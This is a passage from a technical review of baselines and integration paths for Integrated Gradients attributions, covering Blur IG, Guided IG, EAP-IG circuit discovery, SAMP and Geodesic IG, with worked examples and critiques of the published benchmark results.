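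Digitized tissue slides are too large and varied for close matches. Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, cut each slide into patches and represent each patch by features from a pretrained network. To explain a slide with a tumor, they draw the baseline at random from the patches of 30 tumor-free slides. They also apply IG to the squared distance between the logits at the current point and those at the baseline, instead of to a class score. The attributions therefore sum to the squared distance between the slide's logits and the baseline's, rather than to the increase in the tumor score.

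Their test starts with patches from slides of the other class and replaces them with the slide's own patches, highest-ranked first, to see how soon the classifier gets the diagnosis right. With a classifier called CLAM, Contrastive IG scored 0.950 on breast cancer metastases, against 0.891 for plain IG. For one type of lung cancer, it scored 0.603 against 0.396. With a simpler classifier, it scored only slightly higher than plain IG on the breast cancer slides (0.965 against 0.962).

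Every version of IG in the test used the same baseline, so the baseline can't explain these gains. The plain gradient, which needs no baseline, scored 0.893 on the breast cancer slides and 0.396 on the lung cancer slides, about the same as plain IG. Vu and colleagues report that zero vectors and dataset averages worked worse as baselines, but give no scores for them. The test also starts from the same kind of patches as the opposite-class baseline, so it would favor that baseline over these alternatives.

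Close matches are easier to find in tabular data. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) explain a rejected loan application by comparing it with the 100 most similar cases that the model would accept. These cases form the background set for Shapley values, which supplies the values for missing features. An applicant with a new account and no mortgage is compared with similar customers rather than with homeowners who opened their accounts decades ago. Similarity is measured in quantiles, so units don't matter, as with the neutrality baseline.

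Albini and colleagues judge an explanation by how useful it is to the applicant. They assume that the applicant changes only the features with the highest attributions, each in the direction given by the explanation, and measure how much those features must change to alter the decision. In comparisons with three standard background sets, on two credit datasets and one wine-quality dataset, their method, Counterfactual SHAP, required a smaller change more often than a larger one.

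Part of this advantage may come from the directions rather than the attributions. Counterfactual SHAP took its directions from the applicant's 100 neighbors, while the other methods had to use a single direction per feature for the whole dataset. The number of neighbors also has to be chosen, and the best value was between 10 and 100 depending on the dataset. But a lender can show applicants the actual cases behind such an explanation, which isn't possible with a generated image of a healthy lung.

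### Prompts that differ in one word

Researchers often write counterfactual prompts by hand when looking for a language model's circuit for a task, which is the small set of connections between the model's components that is enough to perform it. Activation patching tests a connection directly by replacing its signal with the signal from the counterfactual prompt and measuring the effect. This takes a separate run for every connection, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in signal by a gradient.

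If the gradient at the original prompt is near zero, EAP misses connections that matter. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore averages the gradient along a straight line between the two prompts' embeddings, as IG does. This method, EAP-IG, needs only five steps. The baseline is a minimally changed prompt. For "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", it is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". This comparison is much clearer than one with the all-zero embedding, although the points between the two prompts still don't correspond to any text.

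Hanna and colleagues replaced every signal outside the circuit with the signal from the changed prompt, then tested whether GPT-2 small still performed each of six tasks. Circuits from EAP-IG did as well as or better than those from EAP, though circuits from activation patching sometimes did better than both. As with the tissue slides, the test used the same baseline as the method.

The changed prompt determines what the circuit can include. Both prompts about the cabinet require a verb, so signals that are the same in both receive no credit, even if the model can't produce a verb without them. That is reasonable for a study of how the model handles singular and plural, but a different change to the sentence would reveal a different circuit.

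*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pair of prompts but replaces the straight line with a path like that of IG², which follows the gradient toward the changed prompt's output. In a GPT-2 example, the gradient was close to zero on the first and last fifths of the straight line. The paper reports that its circuits reproduced the model's behavior up to 17.7% better than those of earlier methods.

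Their explanation for this gain is less convincing. Stretches of the path with zero gradient add nothing to the sum, which is correct if the output doesn't change there. The formula also multiplies the average gradient along a curved path by the total change in signal, the same shortcut as in latent IG. And each step has a fixed length, so the path may not end at the changed prompt's signal.

EAP-IG is still used, for example in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which measures how consistent circuits are. But *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and its IG variants all need a second prompt that lines up with the first. Such a prompt is easy to write when "key" is swapped for "keys", but much harder to write for a request to summarize a report.

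### What the second model adds to the explanation

Hand-written prompts and real examples avoid the main objection to generated baselines, that the explanation depends on two models. If the generator blurs fine detail, the baseline differs from the input wherever there is fine detail. If the healthy patients in its training data were mostly young, it may make a patient look younger as well as healthier, and the classifier's response to age will appear in the map of the disease. If the generator fails to change a relevant feature, that feature gets no attribution.

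Researchers who use generators have raised this objection to each other's methods. *GANMEX* argues that an earlier method, which filled in deleted parts of an image with a pretrained generator, produced maps that reflected the generator more than the classifier. Geiger and colleagues make a similar complaint about latent IG.

Their first reply is that IG filters out the generator's mistakes. It multiplies each difference by the classifier's gradient, so a stray change that doesn't affect the classifier gets little credit. Geiger and colleagues tested this by using the raw difference between scan and counterfactual as the explanation, which did worse than IG on nearly every measure. But IG can't credit a feature that the generator left unchanged, because the difference there is zero. It also credits changes that affect the classifier but have nothing to do with the disease.

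Pixels in the generated scans changed more inside the diseased area than outside it, by a factor of 3.2 on manometry, 3.6 on brain scans and 1.7 on chest X-rays with the autoencoder. A second check measured how far sets of scans were from real healthy ones. On brain scans, this distance fell from 1,240 for the original sick patients to 291 for their counterfactuals. On chest X-rays, it fell only from 414 to 388, which fits the weaker results there. These distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are computed from the classifier's own internal features. The autoencoder's search changes the image until the classifier labels it healthy, and an adversarial example could pass the same check.

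Averaging over 50 counterfactuals reduces errors that vary from one image to the next, and it improved the results on chest X-rays and brain scans. But it can't remove a bias that the generator introduces into all 50.

Another reply is to make the generator depend on the classifier. *GANMEX* tested this by replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. With its own baselines, the maps broke down, as they should when no trained classifier is left to explain. It then trained a similar GAN that learned the classes from the data instead of from the classifier. Before the weights were randomized, this GAN's baselines looked much like the originals, but neither they nor the maps changed noticeably afterward. Realistic baselines from an independent generator can therefore produce convincing maps that reveal little about the classifier. The same concern applies to the diffusion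 model in the medical study, which also generates its healthy scans without using the classifier.

Using the classifier to guide the generator could also expose shortcuts. In the earlier example, erasing the small clinic label may be the easiest way to turn "sick" into "healthy". But the same guidance rewards any change that shifts the classifier's output, including the imperceptible ones that realism was supposed to exclude. Only the discriminator, or the limited range of images that an autoencoder can produce, limits such changes. The weights in the generator's loss then determine how far a baseline is a realistic counterfactual rather than an adversarial example.

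## Can blurring or gradient-guided steps replace the choice of baseline?

Realistic counterfactuals require either a trained generator or many similar examples. Two earlier methods from Google researchers need neither because they change the path instead. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the input and gradually sharpens it, which is supposed to remove the need for a separate baseline. Guided IG keeps the user's baseline but uses the model's gradients to decide which pixels to change first.

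### From a blurred image to a sharp one

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, designed Blur IG for images and sound. In such data, a single pixel or moment of sound rarely matters by itself because the information is in edges, textures and frequencies. Blur IG's path consists of copies of the input at different levels of blur, whereas IG's path from a black baseline consists of copies at different levels of brightness.

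Blur IG averages each pixel with its neighborhood, using weights from a Gaussian bell curve. If the input has the value x(u, v) at position (u, v), the blurred image is

L(u, v, α) = Σₘ Σₙ (1/πα) · e^(−(m² + n²)/α) · x(u − m, v − n)

A larger α makes the curve wider and the image blurrier. The curve's standard deviation σ, measured in pixels, is √(α/2). As α shrinks to 0, the image sharpens into the input. Blur IG adds up the gradients along the way:

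A(u, v) = ∫ ∂f/∂L(u, v, α) · ∂L(u, v, α)/∂α dα, with α running from ∞ down to 0

This is the path integral from the first section, with the amount of blur marking the position on the path. The path depends on the input but not on the model, so it isn't adaptive.

The second factor is how fast a pixel changes as the blur changes. It is proportional to the Laplacian of the blurred image, which measures how much a pixel differs from the average of its surroundings. Blur IG therefore favors edges over uniform areas, as IG with a blurred baseline does.

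Because each value of α contributes separately, Blur IG can also show at what scale a network recognizes something. For a steel arch bridge, most of the attribution came from blurs between σ = 6 and σ = 3, so the coarse shape was enough. For a Maltese dog, most came from blurs below σ = 3, plausibly because dog breeds differ in fine detail. In recordings of a violin, the label "music" depended on lower frequencies than the label "violin". IG with a blurred baseline can't separate scales, because its straight-line path adds coarse and fine detail at the same time.

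### Why a Gaussian blur?

Xu and colleagues want a path that only removes features. If an image on the path contains something new, the score may change because the network has detected a different object, and the attribution will then mark things that aren't in the input. A baseline of random noise carries this risk. In their starfish image, IG with such a baseline also marked areas away from the starfish.

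They therefore borrow a rule from scale-space theory, the study of images at different levels of blur. The rule, called causality, concerns local extrema, which are points brighter or darker than everything around them. As the blur increases, a local maximum must not get brighter and a local minimum must not get darker. According to a theorem that Xu and colleagues cite, the Gaussian is the only set of averaging weights that obeys this rule and three others:

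- The weights treat left and right, and horizontal and vertical, alike.
- They change continuously with the amount of blur.
- Blurring by t₁ and then by t₂ has the same effect as blurring once by t₁ + t₂.

This is a principled reason to prefer a Gaussian to other blurs, but it doesn't guarantee that blurring an image creates no new structure. Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, states that the guarantee that the number of local extrema won't increase holds only for one-dimensional signals, such as a sound wave. For images, the guarantee is only that existing extrema don't get stronger, and new ones can still appear. For example, if brightness is drawn as height, an image might have a narrow ridge sloping down from a high hill to a lower one, so that only the high hill has a peak. Blurring wears away the narrow ridge faster than the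 broad hills, and the lower hill can become a second peak.

The theorem also doesn't fully hold for pixels. Lindeberg explains that sampling the bell curve at pixel positions, as the formula above does, loses the guarantee between some pairs of blur levels. Slightly different weights, designed for pixel grids, preserve it. The difference matters mainly when σ is below about 1. At σ = 0.1, the formula would multiply a pixel's own value by about 16 instead of 1, so software should at least rescale the weights to add up to 1.

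The case against fading to black is weaker than the case against noise. Fading breaks the causality rule because it makes local minima darker, but it also reduces contrast. If a dark spot has a value of 1 and its surroundings have a value of 3, halving the brightness gives 0.5 and 1.5, so the contrast falls from 2 to 1. It is hard to see this as adding a feature, and Xu and colleagues themselves note that fading to black creates no new extrema.

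A more basic limitation is that the rule describes pixels, though it was meant to prevent the network from detecting different objects. As Xu and colleagues blurred a violin recording, the network's prediction changed to a synthesizer, then a singing bowl, a sine wave and finally silence. The network most often mistook blurred lemons for ping-pong balls. These are sensible mistakes, and Xu and colleagues count them in the method's favor. But the probability of "lemon" then falls partly because the network has detected a different object.

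### The most blurred image is still a baseline

The blurring technique of Xu and colleagues still has a baseline, the most blurred image, although they write that it "subsumes the baseline" and that there is no need for this parameter. The path starts at that image, and by completeness the attributions add up to f(x) minus the output for it.

Software can't start from infinite blur, so someone has to set a maximum, α_max. Xu and colleagues advise making it large enough that the blurred image contains no information. Sundararajan and colleagues had already recommended the same property for baselines in 2017. The amount of blur needed depends on the image, because high-contrast features stay visible under more blur than faint ones.

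Researchers have chosen different values for the blur width σ. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, ran Blur IG with a maximum σ of 35, while *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used σ = 20 for its blurred baseline. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* documentation cites Blur IG as the motivation for a "blurred baseline" from which the software follows a straight line to the input. Users set σ, and the software uses a black image if they don't.

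A less visible choice is how to handle the image's edges, which can determine whether "infinite blur" means a black image or one of average color. Near an edge, the weighted average needs pixels from beyond the image. Suppose a model adds two pixels with values 2 and 1. If the software fills the space beyond the edges with mirror images of the picture, heavy blurring turns both pixels into their average, 1.5, and the attributions are 0.5 and −0.5. If the software fills the space with black, heavy blurring eventually turns both pixels black, and the attributions are 2 and 1, the same as for IG with a black baseline.

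With mirrored edges, blurring never changes the average color, so Blur IG attributes none of a network's prediction to it. If a classifier recognizes night photographs by their average brightness, the attributions always add up to zero, and in an evenly dark photograph every pixel gets zero. This is another form of the black-pixel problem. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related bias. For a photograph of a baboon, IG with a grayscale copy as the baseline marked the pink face and bottom, while Blur IG marked the outline of the head and limbs.

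The maximum blur is still easier to justify than a baseline color, because a user can keep increasing it until the output for the blurred image stops changing. No comparable test exists for choosing between black and white. For the bridge, most of the attribution came from blurs below σ = 6, so maximums of 20 and 35 would probably give similar results. Individual pixels may still receive attribution after the output stops changing, but a user can check for this by comparing the maps from different maximums.

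Xu and colleagues sum over evenly spaced values of α. With a maximum σ of 35 and 200 steps, only one step would fall below σ = 3, where the dog received most of its attribution. Smaller steps at fine scales would fix this numerical problem.

Blurring also makes sense only if neighboring features are related, as they are in an image or a sound but not in a list of blood test results.

### How much does the blur path help?

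Xu and colleagues tested whether the blurred images were more natural than those on IG's path. They took 50 correctly classified images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. For each image, they followed the path toward the input and recorded the last wrong label before the network settled on the right one. They then measured the distance between the two labels in WordNet, a tree of concepts in which "Maltese" sits under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A shorter distance means a more understandable mistake.

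The average WordNet distance was 8.59 for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a random baseline. A test of whether the true difference was greater than 0.25 only just reached significance, with a statistic of 1.674 against a threshold of 1.660. The evidence that there is some difference is stronger than this margin suggests, because 0.25 is a stricter standard than zero. But the difference is small, and WordNet distance is based on meaning rather than appearance. For lemons, IG had the shorter distance because its most common wrong label was "jackfruit", another fruit. A ping-pong ball looks more like a blurred lemon but is much farther from "lemon" in WordNet.

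They also compared the maps with human-drawn boxes around objects in 9,684 ImageNet images and human-drawn outlines of diseased areas in 141 retina images. The first number in each cell is the object score used in earlier sections, which many papers call AUC. The second is F1, which combines how much of the marked area the map finds with how much of the map lies inside that area. The third is the mean absolute error. Higher is better for the first two, and lower is better for the third.

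| Method | ImageNet | Retina |
|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.710 / 0.674 / 0.219 | 0.828 / 0.307 / 0.062 |
| IG, black and white averaged | 0.729 / 0.681 / 0.216 | 0.818 / 0.296 / 0.062 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.709 / 0.674 / 0.223 | 0.827 / 0.344 / 0.060 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 / 0.693 / 0.209 | 0.831 / 0.293 / 0.061 |
| GradCAM | 0.742 / 0.715 / 0.194 | 0.817 / 0.249 / 0.058 |
| XRAI | 0.836 / 0.786 / 0.149 | 0.805 / 0.285 / 0.068 |

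GradCAM produces coarse maps from a late layer of the network. XRAI sums IG's attributions over segments of the image, which helps with photographs of objects.

On ImageNet, Blur IG slightly beat every version of IG on all three scores. On the retina images, it led by only 0.003 in the object score, while plain IG with random baselines had a clearly better F1 score (0.344 against 0.293) and a marginally lower error. Xu and colleagues say that Blur IG does better on retinas than GradCAM and XRAI, which is true for the object score and F1, but GradCAM had a lower error.

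Some of the individual examples are more persuasive. For a container that the network labeled "eggnog", IG marked the top of the container and Blur IG marked the packaging label. The network classified similar containers without that label as water jugs, which supports Blur IG's attribution. In one retina image, IG with a random baseline marked a bright spot caused by the camera, while Blur IG marked the lesions instead.

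### Why large gradients produce noise

Blur IG's path does not depend on the model. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that this is a weakness of any fixed path, because the path may cross regions where the model behaves erratically. In one of their examples, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the line from a black image to the input, yet the gradient stayed large there. The gradient was almost perpendicular to the line, and images beside the line had much higher or lower scores.

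These gradients cancel in the total, as on any saturated stretch, but can still add noise to the map. Most of this noise would average out over the path if the gradient pointed in a new random direction at every step. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that the gradients at neighboring steps of IG's path were correlated, so the errors could build up and leave specks of attribution on the background.

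Their solution is to look for a path from baseline to input that minimizes

ℓ_noise = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γ′ᵢ(α)| dα

This objective sums the absolute values of the contributions along the path, so positive and negative contributions don't cancel in the total. By completeness, the sum is at least |f(x) − f(x′)|, with equality when every contribution has the same sign. The objective therefore penalizes paths with contributions of opposite sign.

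But contributions can also cancel because the model uses real evidence for and against. Suppose a lender's score is f = x₁ · (1 − x₂), where x₁ is 1 for a good income and x₂ is 1 for a recent bankruptcy. An applicant with a good income and a recent bankruptcy scores 0, as does the baseline (0,0). IG gives the income 0.5 and the bankruptcy −0.5, which correctly suggests that one canceled the other. If the path adds the bankruptcy first, neither change affects the score, so both features get 0 and ℓ_noise falls from 1 to 0. The second explanation is perfect by this objective, but it hides why the applicant's good income didn't help.

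### Moving the smallest gradients first

Minimizing ℓ_noise exactly would require knowing the model's output everywhere. Guided IG uses a greedy rule instead, which takes the cheapest next step without looking further ahead:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their final value, pick the 10% whose partial derivatives are closest to zero.
3. Move only these pixels toward their values in the input. If they all arrive before the step is complete, pick the next group using the same gradient.
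4. Multiply each pixel's change by its partial derivative, and add the result to its attribution.
5. Recompute the gradient and repeat, for 200 steps in the main experiments, until the image equals the input.

A gradient-guided path changes pixels with large gradients later, because their gradients may have shrunk by then. The method needs about as many gradients as IG, but must compute them one after another because each step depends on the last.

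The pay example from the first section shows what the rule does. Pay is f = x₁ · x₂, hours times the hourly rate. The baseline is one unpaid hour, (1,0), and the input is two hours at a rate of 1, (2,1), so pay rises from 0 to 2. Along IG's straight line, the rate averages 0.5 and the hours average 1.5. Each feature changes by 1, so IG gives 0.5 to hours and 1.5 to the rate.

At (1,0), the partial derivative with respect to hours is the rate, which is 0, and the partial derivative with respect to the rate is the hours, which is 1. Guided IG moves the feature with the smaller derivative first, so hours rise from 1 to 2 while the rate stays at 0. The derivative with respect to hours remains 0 during this step, so their attribution is 0. The rate then rises from 0 to 1 with hours at 2 and receives the full 2, which makes the attribution (0,2).

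Both derivatives are zero or positive and both features only increase, so nothing cancels on either path, and ℓ_noise is 2 for both, as it is for any other path on which neither feature decreases. Guided IG is therefore not removing noise from IG's answer. The objective is the same for (0.5, 1.5) and (0, 2), and the greedy rule alone produces the second answer. Hours get no credit because their derivative happened to be zero at the baseline, although doubling the hours doubles the pay of anyone with a wage.

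The baseline still matters as much as before. From the baseline (0,1), which is no hours at the full rate, only the hours change, so Guided IG has to give the attributions (2,0). Like IG, it also gives black pixels no attribution when the baseline is black, because their values never change along the path.

### Anchors tie the path to the straight line

If some pixels reach their final values while others are still black, the intermediate image may not resemble anything in the training data. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore add a second term to the objective, λ times the path's accumulated distance from IG's straight line. When λ is zero, this term does not constrain the path, and when λ is very large, the path has to follow the straight line.

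In practice, the Guided IG path must pass through anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line. K anchors split the line into K + 1 segments, and Guided IG runs on each. In the pay example, one anchor at (1.5, 0.5) creates two segments. Hours still move first in both, but the rate is already 0.5 in the second segment, so hours receive an attribution of 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25.

| Anchors | Hours | Rate |
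|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 1.52 |
| 40 | 0.49 | 1.51 |
| No limit (plain IG) | 0.50 | 1.50 |

With 20 anchors, the result is already close to IG's. The difference can remain larger in a deep network, where gradients may change a lot within one segment.

*Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) argues that anchors make Guided IG rely again on the noisy straight-line path it was supposed to avoid. Kapishnikov and colleagues similarly note that an anchor may itself lie in a region with large gradients.

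### The closed-path test

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a deep network, so Kapishnikov and colleagues constructed a case where they could define it. They define the correct attribution between two points as the average over all possible paths between them. When the two points are the same, every path has a reverse path with the opposite attributions, so the average is zero for every feature.

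A further test used triangles that ran from an image A through random points B and C and back to A. Each method was applied to the three sides, and each pixel's attributions were added up. The further a pixel's sum was from zero, the larger the error. Across 10,000 triangles built from 200 ImageNet images, the mean squared error of IG was 5.2 times that of Guided IG on MobileNet, 4.1 times on Inception and 3.6 times on ResNet.

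The result is consistent across networks, but it doesn't follow from how the method works. In the pay example, the simplest closed path goes from (1,0) to (2,1) and straight back. IG retraces the same line, so its attributions cancel exactly. Guided IG gives (0,2) on the way out. At (2,1), hours again have the smaller derivative, so they move first on the way back, this time at a rate of 1. The return trip gives (−1, −1), and the sum is (−1, 1) instead of zero. The proof that the correct answer is zero relies on pairing each route with its reverse, but Guided IG's route from B to A generally isn't the reverse of its route from A to B.

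The test also favors methods that produce small attributions. Halving all of a method's attributions would cut its squared error to a quarter, and a method that gave every pixel zero would score perfectly. Guided IG is designed to keep absolute attributions small, which may explain part of its advantage. Dividing each method's error by the typical size of its attributions would have made the comparison fairer.

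### The best number of anchors depends on the images

Kapishnikov and colleagues also compared the maps with human annotations, using three baselines and several numbers of anchors. The table shows object scores for ImageNet and Open Images, two sets of everyday photographs, and for 165 retina images. Each cell gives scores for a black baseline, the average of black and white, and the average of two random baselines, in that order.

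| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Retina | Open Images, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.655 / 0.667 / 0.689 | 0.833 / 0.824 / 0.791 | 0.557 / 0.572 / 0.600 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 / 0.738 / 0.722 | 0.619 / 0.544 / 0.510 | 0.630 / 0.625 / 0.607 |
| Guided IG, 10 anchors | 0.702 / 0.722 / 0.709 | 0.850 / 0.837 / 0.751 | 0.626 / 0.636 / 0.617 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 / 0.714 / 0.704 | 0.863 / 0.850 / 0.792 | 0.624 / 0.639 / 0.617 |
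| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.690 / 0.706 / 0.698 | 0.865 / 0.851 / 0.794 | 0.615 / 0.634 / 0.613 |

Blur IG, with its maximum σ of 35, scored 0.662 on ImageNet, 0.619 on Open Images and 0.830 on the retina images.

With a black baseline, Guided IG scored highest on ImageNet without anchors, and its score fell from 0.712 to 0.690 as anchors were added. On the retina images, it scored only 0.619 without anchors, far below plain IG's 0.833 and even below the 0.643 of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. With 40 anchors, it scored 0.865, the best retina result. Choosing the number of anchors on ImageNet would therefore have improved on IG there but produced nearly useless maps for the retina images.

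The best number of anchors also depends on which score is used. Kapishnikov and colleagues ran a second test, similar to an insertion test, that reveals the highest-ranked parts of an image first and measures how quickly the network's probability for the class recovers. On the same ImageNet network, with black and white baselines, the score on this test rose from 0.516 without anchors to 0.551 with 40, while the object score fell from 0.738 to 0.706. On Open Images, Guided IG scored 0.634 on the recovery test without anchors and 0.734 with 40, compared with 0.694 for plain IG.

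Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that Guided IG does well whatever the baseline. On the two sets of photographs, it beat IG with every baseline and number of anchors in the table. On the retina images, however, replacing the black baseline with random ones lowered Guided IG's score with 20 anchors from 0.863 to 0.792. This drop of 0.071 is more than twice Guided IG's 0.030 gain over IG with a black baseline. It is also larger than IG's drop of 0.042, so the adaptive path made the result more sensitive to the baseline here.

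The baseline can matter more than the path on photographs too. When Kapishnikov and colleagues fed attributions into XRAI, IG with a black baseline scored 0.765 on ImageNet. Switching the path to Guided IG without anchors raised the score to 0.829, while keeping IG and using random baselines raised it to 0.843.

Later comparisons by other teams are also mixed. For example, plain IG located lung nodules better than Guided IG did in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026).

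### What could a user justify in advance?

Some of these settings only control numerical accuracy. For Guided IG, using more steps and a smaller fraction of pixels per step brings the result closer to the ideal greedy rule's, so a user can refine both until the map stops changing. The same approach works for the number of steps in Blur IG and, in most cases, its maximum blur.

In other settings, the choice of baseline depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how a photograph's shapes and textures led to the prediction has good reason to start from a blurred copy, and should mirror the edges so that a black frame doesn't appear. There is equally good reason to avoid blur when the question is about color. Guided IG still needs a baseline that represents the right comparison, and its greedy rule doesn't help find one.

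Adding anchors changes the definition of attribution being used and doesn't make the result more accurate. There are sound arguments for more anchors, because a free path can stray into unrealistic images, and for fewer, because a straight path can run through erratic gradients. Neither argument determines how many to use. The weight λ doesn't help either, because it balances attribution against distance in pixel values, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other.

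Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as a reasonable default. With a black baseline, this setting beat IG on all three datasets in the table, but they suggested it after seeing those results. A user could still adopt it for new data, as long as they commit to it before looking at any scores. It would also be sensible to compute the map with 0, 20 and 40 anchors. The choice hardly matters for an image if its maps agree, but if they disagree, as they must have on many of the retina images, the user needs annotations or other outside evidence to decide between them.

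## Is there a best path, and what would it optimize?

Guided IG's objective, the sum of absolute contributions along the path, doesn't distinguish between very different attributions, so the method's greedy rule determines which one it produces. Other researchers have proposed objectives based on the attributions a path produces, the model's gradients, the images along the path, or the model's predictions for those images.

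In the pay example, pay is f = x₁ · x₂, hours times rate, and it rises from 0 to 2 as the path runs from (0,0) to (2,1). The total absolute attribution is again 2 for every path on which neither feature falls, but hours can receive anything from 0 to 2. A criterion would be useful here only if it selected one of these splits and there were a reason to prefer that split.

### Concentrating the credit

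Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, call a path best if it maximizes the variance of the attributions:

Var(A) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā)²

Here Ā is the average attribution. The endpoints fix the total, so a higher variance means a few features hold more of it. For example, the criterion prefers (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The stated aim is clarity, through "aesthetic and sparse interpretations".

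In the pay example, (2,0) and (0,2) tie for the highest variance, and IG's (1,1) has the lowest. But pay requires both hours and a rate, so an explanation that credits only one of them is clear but misleading. Zhang and colleagues reply that the axioms of path methods keep essential features from being ignored, and illustrate this with a model that counts blue pixels. Each pixel counts separately in that model, so every path gives it the same attribution, and the choice of path can't concentrate the attribution on fewer pixels.

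The criterion also has no maximum unless someone restricts the paths. Suppose the rate first rises to 100, then the hours rise to 2, and then the rate falls to 1. Hours receive 200 and the rate receives −198. A larger detour would raise the variance further. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow only paths that move a fixed number of pixels at a time, each directly to its final value. There are still far too many of these to compare, so their method, Salient Manipulation Path (SAMP), searches greedily:

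1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Multiply each unmoved pixel's partial derivative by the change it still has to make.
3. Move the pixels with the largest products, and add each pixel's product to its attribution.
4. Repeat until every pixel has its final value.

An improved version, SAMP++, limits the size of each step and averages each gradient with earlier gradients. The argument for the greedy search depends on the attributions of different pixels being nearly independent. Zhang and colleagues leave open how close the search comes to the true maximum.

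SAMP's search can completely miss the attribution with the highest variance. At the previous section's baseline of one unpaid hour, (1,0), raising the rate would increase pay and raising the hours would not, so the search moves the rate first. The rate receives 1 and then the hours receive 1, which gives a variance of zero, the lowest possible. Guided IG's answer from this baseline, (0,2), has the maximum variance that SAMP seeks.

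SAMP still does very well on insertion and deletion. On 100 ImageNet images, SAMP++ scored 1.116 on insertion and 0.145 on deletion, compared with 0.725 and 0.197 for IG. (Insertion scores can exceed 1 because they are relative to the class score of the full image.) However, its search closely resembles these tests. By default, SAMP searches once from the input to a black image and once from a blurred image to the input, then adds the results. The deletion test also ends at a black image, and the insertion test also starts from a blurred one.

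Run separately and without gradient averaging, each search direction did well on only one of the two metrics. The search toward black scored 0.108 on deletion but only 0.659 on insertion, below IG. The search from the blurred image scored 1.330 on insertion but 0.199 on deletion, no better than IG. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the blurred image with a black, white or random one, the insertion score fell from 1.130 to between 0.68 and 0.78. They acknowledge that the scores are best when the baselines match those used in the test.

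A test without this overlap showed a smaller gain. It checks whether the highest-ranked point lies on the object, which was true for 80.8% of images with SAMP++ and 76.3% with IG.

### Avoiding steep gradients

In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) look for the shortest path under a measure of length that depends on the model. They illustrate a flaw they see in IG with a small network that separated two crescent-shaped groups of points. The network's output was nearly constant away from the boundary, yet IG gave some points with almost the same output very different attributions, with a large positive value for one feature and a large negative value for the other.

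Their method, Geodesic IG, takes its name from geodesics, the shortest paths on a curved surface. It defines the length of a path as

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ |∇f(γ(α)) · γ′(α)| dα

The expression inside the bars is the rate at which the output changes along the path, so the length is the total amount the output rises and falls. It can't be less than |f(x) − f(x′)|, and every path on which the output never falls reaches this minimum. In the pay example, that includes every path on which neither feature falls. These paths all have length 2, so the criterion doesn't distinguish between (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2).

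The shortest path is rarely unique, even where the model isn't flat, because moving at right angles to the gradient adds no length. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that the path isn't unique in flat regions, but argue that this causes no trouble in practice.

They also propose an axiom that the absolute attributions should add up to |f(x) − f(x′)|, which rules out cancellation between features. According to their theorem, a path satisfies this axiom exactly when it is a geodesic. A counterexample is a lender's score equal to income minus debt, f = x₁ − x₂, with baseline (0,0) and input (2,1). Every path gives attributions of (2, −1), because the partial derivatives are constant. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the score rises by only 1, so no path satisfies the axiom, even though the straight line is a geodesic. The proof assumes that a geodesic always follows the gradient, but following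 the gradient from (0,0) would never lead to (2,1). The negative attribution is also correct, since the debt lowered the score.

In practice, Salek and Enguehard use two approximations, and both replace the original length with something that can choose:

- For models with few features, they sample points and link each one to its nearest neighbors. The cost of a link is its ordinary length times the size of the gradient along it. A standard algorithm then finds the cheapest route from baseline to input.
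- For images, they start with the straight line and adjust its points to reduce two penalties, one for distance from the line and one for the size of the gradient. A weight β sets the balance, and a further term keeps the ends of the path near the baseline and the input.

The link cost uses the full size of the gradient regardless of the path's direction, so it penalizes movement that the original definition does not. In the pay example, the size of the gradient equals the distance from (0,0). The path with the lowest total link cost is therefore the straight line to the input, at 2.5, compared with 3.46 for raising the rate first and 4.08 for raising the hours first. The second approximation also keeps the points on the straight line, because moving back along it reduces the gradient most directly. Both approximations therefore give IG's answer, (1,1), which the original criterion did not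 single out.

On the crescents, Salek and Enguehard ranked the points by total absolute attribution and checked whether the top half belonged to the class being explained. Across noise levels, the first approximation scored 0.531 and IG 0.487, with a maximum of 0.6. The test mostly measures whether a method satisfies the new axiom. If the method does, its total absolute attribution equals the change in output, so the split between the two features doesn't affect the score.

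The test on photographs is more informative. It used 100 images and a ConvNext network, and measured how much the class probability fell when the highest-ranked pixels were masked. The summary score was 0.27 for Geodesic IG, 0.21 for IG and 0.16 for a random ranking. Salek and Enguehard didn't tune β, so better results may be possible, but they report no confidence intervals. Geodesic IG took about 14 minutes per image, compared with about a second for IG.

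Geodesic IG marked black jet planes that IG with a black baseline missed. A black pixel can receive credit on a curved path because the path can move it away from black and back. The pixel has the same value at both ends, so its credit depends entirely on how the path changes it in between.

### Controlling the images along the way

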